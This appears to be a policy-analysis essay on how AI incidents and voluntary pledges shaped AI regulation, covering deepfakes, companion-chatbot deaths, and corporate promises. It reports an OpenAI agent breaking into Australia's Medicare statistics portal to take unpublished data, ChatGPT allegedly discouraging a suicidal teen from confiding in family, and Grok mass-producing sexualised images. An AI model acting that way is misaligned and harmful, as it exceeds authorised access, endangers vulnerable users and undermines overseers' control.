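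"Big Tech" is also an awkward name for the companies that gained most. OpenAI and Anthropic were young firms, although they depended on money and computing power from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. France and Germany resisted the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two European start-ups. Taeihagh himself says in *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, published by the National University of Singapore, that states are far from passive and that public backlash can still stop the companies.

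### Who took part, and what they discussed

In *Governance fix*, Ulnicane (2024) examined the G7's Hiroshima process, reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the Bletchley summit, and found that a few developed countries dominated these first international responses to generative AI. The G7 and the OECD consist mostly of rich countries, so her choice of cases makes this result likely. China regulated generative AI before any of them, and in October 2023 the UN secretary-general appointed an advisory body on AI with members from 33 countries.

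The Bletchley summit is a better test of her argument, because its organisers could choose whom to invite. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed its declaration, including China, India, Brazil and Nigeria, but participation in the testing was narrower. A handful of mostly American companies promised access to their models, and only the British and American governments announced institutes to use it.

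Ulnicane's other criticism is harder to answer. In her own summary, *Governance fix for generative AI?*, she writes that officials treated governance as something experts could design quickly, without asking the public what the technology was for. She compares this to a "technological fix", in which engineers offer a quick solution to a social problem. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals had complained in an open letter to Sunak before the summit that the event shut out the people AI would affect most. The American process was somewhat more open, since Biden met civil society groups, and Givens and her allies got much of what they wanted.

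Other observers see 2023 mainly as the year when governments began to discuss severe risks from AI seriously and in public. The change was large in the United States, where a 2016 White House report had concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report tests for self-replication. Britain's government had already taken such risks seriously in its 2021 strategy, but gave them only one sentence and no budget.

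The joint statements changed in a similar way. The G7's code of conduct lists eleven actions for AI developers and explicitly builds on principles that the OECD adopted in 2019, but it adds risks such as models that copy themselves. Christodorescu and colleagues found that almost every general concern in the Bletchley Declaration had appeared in earlier international agreements. The declaration stood out for its attention to the most capable models, including dangers that might arise because people did not fully understand or control them. Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, quote its warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments that signed it promised to keep talking and to build a shared understanding of the evidence, but did not promise to pass any particular law.

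## Incidents with identifiable victims: lawsuits, rulings and statutes

The governments that met at Bletchley Park mostly discussed harms that had not yet happened. But AI systems were also starting to hurt particular people, who could name a culprit, sue and tell legislators what had happened. If having identifiable victims matters, the rules made after their injuries should be firmer than the promises made after ChatGPT's release.

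The table covers four cases. Its second column counts the days to the first public step by an official body, even if that step was only an investigation or a bill.

| Event | First official step | Legal basis | Penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls in a cloned Biden voice, 21 January 2024 | State investigation, after 1 day | Telephone laws of 1991 and 2009 | $6 million fine for the organiser | Ruling in force, organiser acquitted of state crimes |
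| Sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift, 24 January 2024 | Senate bill, after 6 days | Take It Down Act of 2025 | Up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child | In force, including duties for platforms |
| Death of Sewell Setzer, a Character.AI user, 28 February 2024 | Texas investigation, after 288 days (51 after his mother sued) | Product liability, then new state laws | Damages, at least $1,000 per violation in California | First suits settled, others pending |
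| OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 | Government review, after 97 days (14 after OpenAI reported it) | New Australian laws planned | None yet | Legislation expected in 2027 |

### The fake Biden call

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters answered calls in which a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's told them to stay at home and save their votes for November. Within three weeks, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law generally requires callers to get someone's consent before playing them an artificial or prerecorded voice.

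The FCC had done most of the work on its ruling before the fake call. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), describes these preparations. In November 2023 the FCC opened an inquiry and wrote that voice cloning appeared to fall under the 1991 law. On 16 January, five days before the call, 26 state attorneys general asked it to confirm this. No commenter disagreed. The chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, announced her proposal about a week before the ruling came out, according to Cooley's *FCC* (2024), a law firm's summary. The commissioners adopted the ruling on 2 February, twelve days after the call.

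The ruling's main text doesn't discuss the New Hampshire call, which appears only in the title of a news article in a footnote. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks described the call in a separate statement. Rosenworcel alluded to it in hers, along with a fake Tom Hanks selling dental plans and "a vile video featuring Taylor Swift". The call probably hastened the ruling by weeks or months, but the FCC was already close to making it.

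The ruling also did not ban AI-generated voices in robocalls outright, although the FCC (2024) announced in a news release that it had made them illegal. The law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that such calls remain legal under the same restrictions as other recorded calls. One exception lets callers with no commercial purpose make up to three recorded calls a month to a landline without consent. Political campaigns can use this exception, but they must still say truthfully who is calling.

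Regulators imposed the penalties under other laws. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, admitted arranging the calls. In September 2024 the FCC fined him $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 because he had made the calls appear to come from a local Democrat's number. A phone company that carried them paid $1 million. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. He told reporters he would not pay the federal fine.

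Kramer said he had staged the call to show how dangerous AI was and to get regulators to act. He was in serious legal trouble when he said this, so it may be an excuse. But if he was telling the truth, he deliberately created a focusing event, though one that doesn't meet Birkland's strict definition.

### Taylor Swift, Elliston Berry and the Take It Down Act

Three days after the fake Biden call, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift began to spread on the social network X. People viewed one post about 47 million times before X removed it. On 30 January a bipartisan group of senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who made or shared them. The senators could act quickly because the bill extended a right to sue that Congress had created in 2022 for victims whose real intimate pictures had been shared. The Senate passed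 the bill that July without a vote against it, but the House of Representatives never took it up.

The Take It Down Act, which did pass, began with an earlier case. In October 2023, three months before the Swift images, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to turn ordinary photographs of her and her friends into nude ones and posted them on Snapchat. Her mother spent months trying to get them removed, until the staff of Senator Ted Cruz of Texas contacted the company and got them taken down. In June 2024, Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill, which would require platforms to remove such images when victims ask.

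The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone, real or fake, without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it in April 2025 by 409 votes to 2, and Donald Trump signed it on 19 May. Melania Trump had campaigned for it, and Berry had attended the president's address to Congress as a guest.

Swift's fame made more people aware of the problem, but Berry's case fits the law better. A schoolgirl without a star's lawyers and millions of fans to report a post needs a rule that makes a company answer her. Some states had acted long before either case; Virginia, for example, extended its law on intimate images to faked ones in 2019. The two events therefore hastened a federal law that somebody would probably have proposed anyway, and Berry's did more to shape its requirements.

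Civil liberties groups objected that the act has no effective penalty for false requests, so people could use it to remove lawful material they dislike. They could cite Trump, who told Congress that he would use the bill for himself too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rule, and its leaders now answer to the president.

### What Grok showed about the new law

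In late December 2025, before the removal rule applied, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

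Congress had given platforms a year to prepare for the 48-hour rule, so X had no duty under it until 19 May 2026. The criminal part was already in force, but it applies to whoever knowingly publishes an image, so prosecutors could more easily have used it against a user than against the company whose chatbot had made and posted the picture. The act also relies on victims to find and report images, which gives them little protection when a chatbot can make another one in seconds.

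Other authorities had laws they could use immediately. India's technology ministry demanded action from X on 2 January. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok the following week. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. By then the company had restricted image generation on X to paying users and later said it would stop Grok from depicting real people in revealing clothes.

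The scandal prompted action on stalled legislation in both Britain and the United States. The British Parliament had made it a crime to create such images in a law of June 2025, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until early February 2026. The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act for a second time on 13 January 2026, two years after the bill was first introduced.

### The deaths of young chatbot users

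Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to one based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and he killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She claimed that they had designed a defective product, failed to warn families about it, and let it draw her son into a sexual and emotional relationship.

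No official body seems to have acted on the death before she sued. Texas opened an investigation into Character.AI in December, days after two families there filed their own suit. The public and policymakers could not respond to a death known only to the family, so the lawsuit was the event that drew their attention.

Garcia could sue under existing American law on product liability and negligence, but it was unclear whether that law covered a chatbot. Character.AI argued that the chatbot's output was speech that its users had a constitutional right to receive. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as speech, and she let most of the claims proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on confidential terms, leaving no final court decision on who was liable.

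In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death that April. They said ChatGPT had discussed suicide with him at length and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. Sixteen days after the suit, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they tested chatbots that act as companions. The FTC can issue such orders without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

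These cases led to California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, more directly than any other event in this section led to a rule. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, a hundred days after Garcia sued, and she testified for it. No comparable bill is known from before her suit, although since 2019 California had required some bots to disclose that they were bots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025.

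Since January 2026, companies that offer companion chatbots in California have had to do the following:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- keep and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, including referring them to a crisis service
- remind users they know to be under 18, every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
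- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images for those users or urging them into sexual conduct.

From July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more, so the law can be enforced even if a regulator lacks the budget or interest to act.

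New York had passed similar rules five months earlier, in its state budget, with fines of up to $15,000 a day. Both laws mainly require warnings and procedures. The deaths made it hard for legislators to do nothing, but companies still had plenty of room to influence the legislation. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. He said it might amount to a total ban for minors. Some children's groups had already withdrawn their support from SB 243 because late amendments had weakened it.

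Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued it in October. Tech Policy Press also counted more than a dozen private suits. Character.AI, once worth over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October, and in December it said a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform. Whether or not the suits caused the bankruptcy, it makes any damages the company owes harder to collect.

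### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

The harm was less serious in Australia, where the victim was a government agency. In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal AI agent research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get unpublished data from a health institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and took both public and unpublished data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister gave to Parliament. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

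OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. The email went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it a day and a half later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. A legal duty to report would have dealt with OpenAI's delay, but not the government's.

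On 24 September, after the breach became public, the prime minister's department published terms for a rapid review of laws, penalties and reporting duties. Days later the government ordered departments to check their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator.

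Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese wants "significant penalties" for companies that break safety and security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. He said the direct effects of the breach had been minor, but the next breach might be worse.

Much of this was already in preparation. In July, two months before Albanese learned of the breach, he launched an Office of AI to coordinate new national standards. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) lists the standards' subjects as energy, copyright, productivity, education and labour rights, though he was also working on risks to children and national security. The review's official *Terms of Reference*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), say the review would inform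 those standards.

The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported in September that Australia was already planning AI laws from 2027. The date was unchanged in December, so the breach doesn't seem to have brought the laws forward. But it moved security, incident reports and penalties much higher on a list of priorities that had begun with energy and copyright.

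The breach also exposed a gap in criminal law. "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking," Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Reuters in a report carried by The Straits Times. But hacking laws generally require that a person meant to break in, and OpenAI said the incident was unintentional. ABC News reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

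The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company would be guilty if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. The drafters could again borrow from existing law, since Australia has had an offence of this type since 2024 for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials.

None of this is currently binding. The recommendation on reporting asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no starting date. The government also withheld the review's full report, so outsiders can't compare the investigators' findings with what ministers now propose.

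### Do the American bills of 2026 respond to incidents?

Representatives Lieu and Moran named two incidents when they introduced their kill-switch bill in July 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader bills that are harder to connect to particular events. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026.

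The FRONTIER Act of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the oldest and least prescriptive. On 4 June, two weeks before the Medicare breach, she and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft AI bill, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act had a bill number by 27 July, when *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described it. The breach can't have influenced that version, because OpenAI did not tell Australia about it until September. The attack on Hugging Face earlier in July might have, but it probably came too late to be the reason for the bill.

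Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, came out around the start of December. By then it was well known in Congress that AI agents had broken into computers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a description that fits both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach. Those incidents may have prompted the provision, but lawyers had discussed such liability for years. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing, so the bill may be based more on existing practice than on any incident.

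On 16 September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many allies wrote to Senate leaders calling for binding federal standards, citing "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts. The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The day before, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, had reported that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

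The FTC's 2026 inquiry has a clearer link. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC relied on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which Congress gave it in 1938. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence under that power, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks that order.

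### Why some answers came quickly

The fastest official acts in these cases reinterpreted or applied existing laws. The FCC decided that a word in a 1991 statute covered a new technology, and Ofcom opened its investigation under a law passed in 2023. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommended this approach, calling existing rules the "second-best tools" for new AI problems and often better than waiting for legislators to write new ones.

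The robocall ruling later illustrated a weakness of this approach. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court decided, in a case about unwanted faxes, that trial judges need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. A judge could now decide that a cloned voice isn't "artificial", despite the FCC's ruling. This is unlikely, since a federal appeals court had already described artificial voices as including AI-generated ones.

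Officials who needed a new statute moved fastest when someone had already drafted one. The DEFIANCE Act appeared six days after the Swift images, and Britain's offence needed only a minister's signature. Padilla had less to start from, and his bill took nearly nine months to become law, which is still quick for a legislature. Kingdon would predict these differences, because someone still has to draft a proposal before an event can bring it forward.

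Incidents with identifiable victims seem to have produced firmer rules than films or product launches did. Prison terms, a right to sue and a removal deadline apply even to people who never agreed to them, unlike the voluntary commitments of July 2023. But these four cases are well known partly because officials responded to them. Stix and Maas also wrote that high-profile incidents had driven shifts in AI policy, but their examples have the same selection bias.

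Other incidents with identifiable victims led to much less legal change. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, though the car's safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Congress passed no law on self-driving cars. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He eventually won a settlement that changed the department's rules, but no federal statute followed.

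The successful cases had other advantages. Hardly anyone will publicly defend fake nude pictures of schoolgirls, and both parties want to be seen protecting children. The remedies also cost most companies little. By contrast, police forces wanted to keep facial recognition, and car makers wanted to keep testing. Weak opposition may therefore explain part of the success that seems to come from having an identifiable victim.

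### Are laws made for victims too narrow?

People who worry about catastrophic risks have a serious objection to making law this way. Victims draw attention to the harm they suffered, and legislators write rules about that harm. Requiring a reminder to take a break every three hours, for example, does not prevent someone from using a model to design a pathogen. Some disasters may also happen without smaller incidents first, and if the first incident has millions of victims, a law passed in response comes too late. Grok was a small example of this weakness. Congress had legislated about people who shared fake images, and within months the urgent problem was a company's tool that mass-produced them.

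One reply is that an injury can help pass a law that covers more than that injury, if a wider proposal is ready. The injuries caused by thalidomide, for example, helped to pass a rule about whether drugs work. Something similar may be happening in Australia, where an incident with minor effects led the government to propose rules on "misaligned behaviour", whether or not the behaviour has hurt anyone. Legislators can also act without victims, as some American states did when they passed laws on the most capable models. Legislators can pass both kinds of law, although the two compete for their time.

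Aviation offers a better model than either a purely preventive law or a purely reactive one. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never heard about it. The crash led the US government to set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, so that dangers could be found before they killed anyone. The system began in 1976 and still operates.

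A reporting rule for AI incidents could serve the same purpose, but only if developers notice what their systems have done. The United crew knew at once that they had nearly crashed, but OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to record the Medicare breach, and its staff found it only by reviewing billions of training and test runs.

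## Did companies keep what they promised?

Until governments require companies to report AI incidents, the public mostly depends on what companies promise to do and disclose. They have made such promises after protests by their own staff, after the murder of George Floyd, after ChatGPT's release and, in 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. No law enforces these promises as such, so someone has to follow each one for years to find out whether the company kept it.

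### Google's weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping with it. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and six days later Pichai published the company's AI principles.

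The principles listed four kinds of work that Google would not do. One was building weapons or other technology whose main purpose was to injure people. Pichai said Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. When the contract became public, Google had said it was already developing policies on the use of machine learning, so the protest may only have hastened the principles. But the weapons pledge follows the employees' demand so closely that the protest probably led Google to include it.

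The pledge seems to have been partly why Google withdrew in October 2018 from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. The company said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked the government certifications for part of it. In 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of the replacement contract, worth up to $9 billion. Selling computing power to the Pentagon did not break the pledge as Pichai had worded it, although the employees' letter had said that Google should not be in the business of war.

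In a letter signed in May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees cited the AI principles and asked the company to end its military contracts. Google kept the contracts, and on 4 February 2025 it removed from the principles the whole list of work it would not do. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it doesn't rule out weapons.

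Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months, until long after public interest in Project Maven had faded. Google probably ended it more because of competition than because the public had forgotten. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and other rivals were seeking Pentagon business. Google needed nobody's permission to make the change and faced no penalty for it.

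### An ethics council that never met

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders who would discuss how to apply the principles. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. One member withdrew within days. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

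The council could have advised Google but could not have stopped a product, so Google lost little oversight by closing it. Google's employees had more influence than the council was likely to have. They had forced the company to give up a contract in 2018 and the council in 2019. But this influence depended on thousands of them being angry at once. In April 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract.

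### Facial recognition after George Floyd

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020. Between 8 and 11 June, during nationwide protests, three large technology companies limited their sales of facial recognition.

| Company | Promise in June 2020 | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering general-purpose facial recognition | IBM has not withdrawn it, but took a British contract in 2023 that included matching faces |
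| Amazon | To keep police from using its face-matching software for a year | Amazon extended it indefinitely in May 2021 and has announced no end |
| Microsoft | To sell none to US police departments until a national law regulates it | Congress has passed no such law, and Microsoft added a similar rule for OpenAI's models on its cloud in 2024 |

All three promises are open to interpretation. The £54.7 million British contract was for a system that helps police and immigration officers identify people from fingerprints and photographs. IBM said the system was not general-purpose software and could not be used for mass surveillance. In January 2024 reporters noticed that the US Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis software. Amazon replied that its limit applied only when police compared faces in criminal investigations, and that Rekognition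 did many other things. Microsoft's promise not to sell to police departments left unclear whether it could still sell to federal agencies.

The case for these limits predated the protests, which hastened them. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, including IBM's and Microsoft's, that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft had been asking for regulation since the summer of 2018, and in 2019 San Francisco banned city agencies from using facial recognition.

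Amazon and Microsoft have not withdrawn their limits on police use of facial recognition, whereas Google has withdrawn its weapons pledge. Both companies also wrote the limits into their customer terms, so a police department that ignored them would be breaking a contract. The limits probably cost the companies little revenue, because American police bought most of their facial recognition from specialists such as Clearview AI and NEC, which made no such promise and kept selling it.

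### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines all eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration. It covers the 15 original signatories and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The paper splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers each one for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

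Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and gave a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. For example, companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and the researchers had to decide what would count. They looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and found enough evidence only at Google and Inflection.

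The average score was 52 percent in the version that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. Other versions give slightly different averages. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The abstract names only OpenAI as the leader, but the detailed results give Anthropic and Microsoft the same score. The scores of the six Frontier Model Forum members average about 77 percent, but the paper gives 74.4. Given these discrepancies, differences of a few points between companies mean little.

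Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The researchers turned this commitment into three questions:

- Does the company describe cybersecurity measures that protect its model weights?
- Does it have a programme for detecting threats from insiders?
- Does it limit access to the weights to staff who need it?

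A company earned one point for each answer it had documented in public. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored two out of three, for describing a secure research environment and a system for controlling access. Anthropic also scored two and was the only company to mention an insider-threat programme. Eleven companies scored nothing. The average score was 16.7 percent, or eight of the 48 points available to the 16 companies. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic earned six of those, which leaves one each for Amazon and Google.

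### Why silence counts as failure

A company that scored zero may still have excellent security for its models and prefer not to discuss it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept others privately. They counted silence as failure because the companies had made their promises in public and outsiders can't check practices that companies don't disclose. Their method also treats companies equally in that each can raise its score by publishing more.

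Security is the hardest case for this method, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. But at least one company had answered each of the three questions in public, so some disclosure is evidently possible. A company gives away very little by saying it has a programme for catching dishonest employees. Theft is still a real danger. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing hundreds of files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres.

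Some companies were no more forthcoming when asked. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked companies what they had done about each White House commitment. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, wrote that security was a priority and described how the company encrypted its customers' data, but did not mention model weights or insiders. Google addressed the commitments one by one. Under model weights and insider threats, it described its general infrastructure, a security framework it "can apply" there, and a new industry coalition, but named no programme against insiders.

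Other scores are too generous. The highest average, 92.2 percent, was for marking AI-generated pictures and sound, but many companies earned those points because they made no such products. All 16 earned a point for having a forum to share information just by belonging to a consortium run by NIST. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platform prevents it from detecting some abuse. An average of 52 percent therefore means that the researchers found public evidence, sometimes weak, for about half of what the companies had said they would do, not that the companies kept half their promises.

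The audit also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, while the next eight averaged 42.5 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Without them, OpenAI would probably still have continued the outside testing it had begun with GPT-4.

Vague wording made some promises easy to keep. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* examined the commitment to reward outsiders who report problems. OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models, while Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's schemes excluded tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked companies' safety work, told Transformer that even a scheme with many exclusions "arguably complies". Wang and colleagues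 later found an average score of 34.4 percent for this commitment, with eight companies at zero.

The White House had set no deadline for reporting and no system for monitoring the companies. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and suggest a public report after six months. They also want governments to tailor commitments to each company's business, since some signatories hardly develop models and have few weights to protect.

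### The 2024 election accord

On 16 February 2024, twenty technology companies announced at the Munich Security Conference that they would take "reasonable precautions" against AI-generated material meant to deceive voters (PBS, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, 2024). Seven more joined later (Munich Security Conference, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*). The companies promised, among other things, to build tools for identifying such material, respond to it when it appeared on their platforms, and tell the public what they were doing.

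The accord would probably have existed without the fake Biden robocall of four weeks earlier, although Good Morning America linked the two. The call did not set the date, because the conference takes place every February. More than 60 countries were due to vote that year, and several of the companies had already published election policies. The call may still have persuaded some companies to sign.

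The Brennan Center (2024) praised some of the pledges but called them "entirely unenforceable". By May, researchers and policymakers were complaining to CyberScoop that they had seen too little concrete action. A year after the signing, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared what companies had reported on three occasions:

- In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner wrote to the signatories, and 85 percent of them gave him some information.
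- In September the accord's own website offered space for progress reports, and fewer than half the companies sent one.
- In December the Brennan Center wrote to all 27, and 12 replied.

The companies that responded covered an average of 66.4 percent of the eight commitments, or a little more than five. This figure measures how many commitments a company wrote about, an even easier test than the one Wang and colleagues set. In the Brennan Center's appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the reviewers say they assumed good faith and accepted the companies' claims as true. They excused companies from commitments that did not apply to them. Arm, for example, was not expected to label posts because it designs processors and does not host any.

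Some replies had useful detail. Google told Warner about information panels for voters and a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund, but X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation without saying what they did. Only six companies answered all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election in 2024. This doesn't show that the accord worked, since nobody knows what would have happened without it, and the companies hadn't agreed on a measure of success. They had also left civil society groups out of the accord, so no outsider had a right to check their claims. The Brennan Center proposed that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits.

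### The ethics-washing debate

Critics had described these weaknesses before the White House commitments existed. Ben Wagner's 2018 essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* argued that companies were offering ethics in place of law, and that they could shop around for principles that demanded little of them. Wagner, who studies technology policy, did not reject ethics schemes altogether, but he wanted them to have outside participation, independent oversight, open procedures and a stable list of standards, among other safeguards. Google's council would have provided outside participation but little else, and the company's change of principles in 2025 shows why Wagner wanted the list to be stable.

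The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of 52 experts whom the European Commission asked to write ethics guidelines for AI. He worked on a list of "red lines", or uses that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and scoring citizens on their behaviour. In April 2019, four days after Google dissolved its council, he wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that others in the group, many of them from industry, had insisted on removing the red lines. He called this ethics washing, though he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world at the time.

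Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, went further that December in The Intercept, arguing that technology companies had promoted and paid for academic work on "ethical AI" to head off legal limits on products such as facial recognition. Floridi, who had spent nine days on Google's council, published a milder criticism that year. He distinguished superficial measures that make a company look more ethical than it is from the use of ethics to delay or weaken laws.

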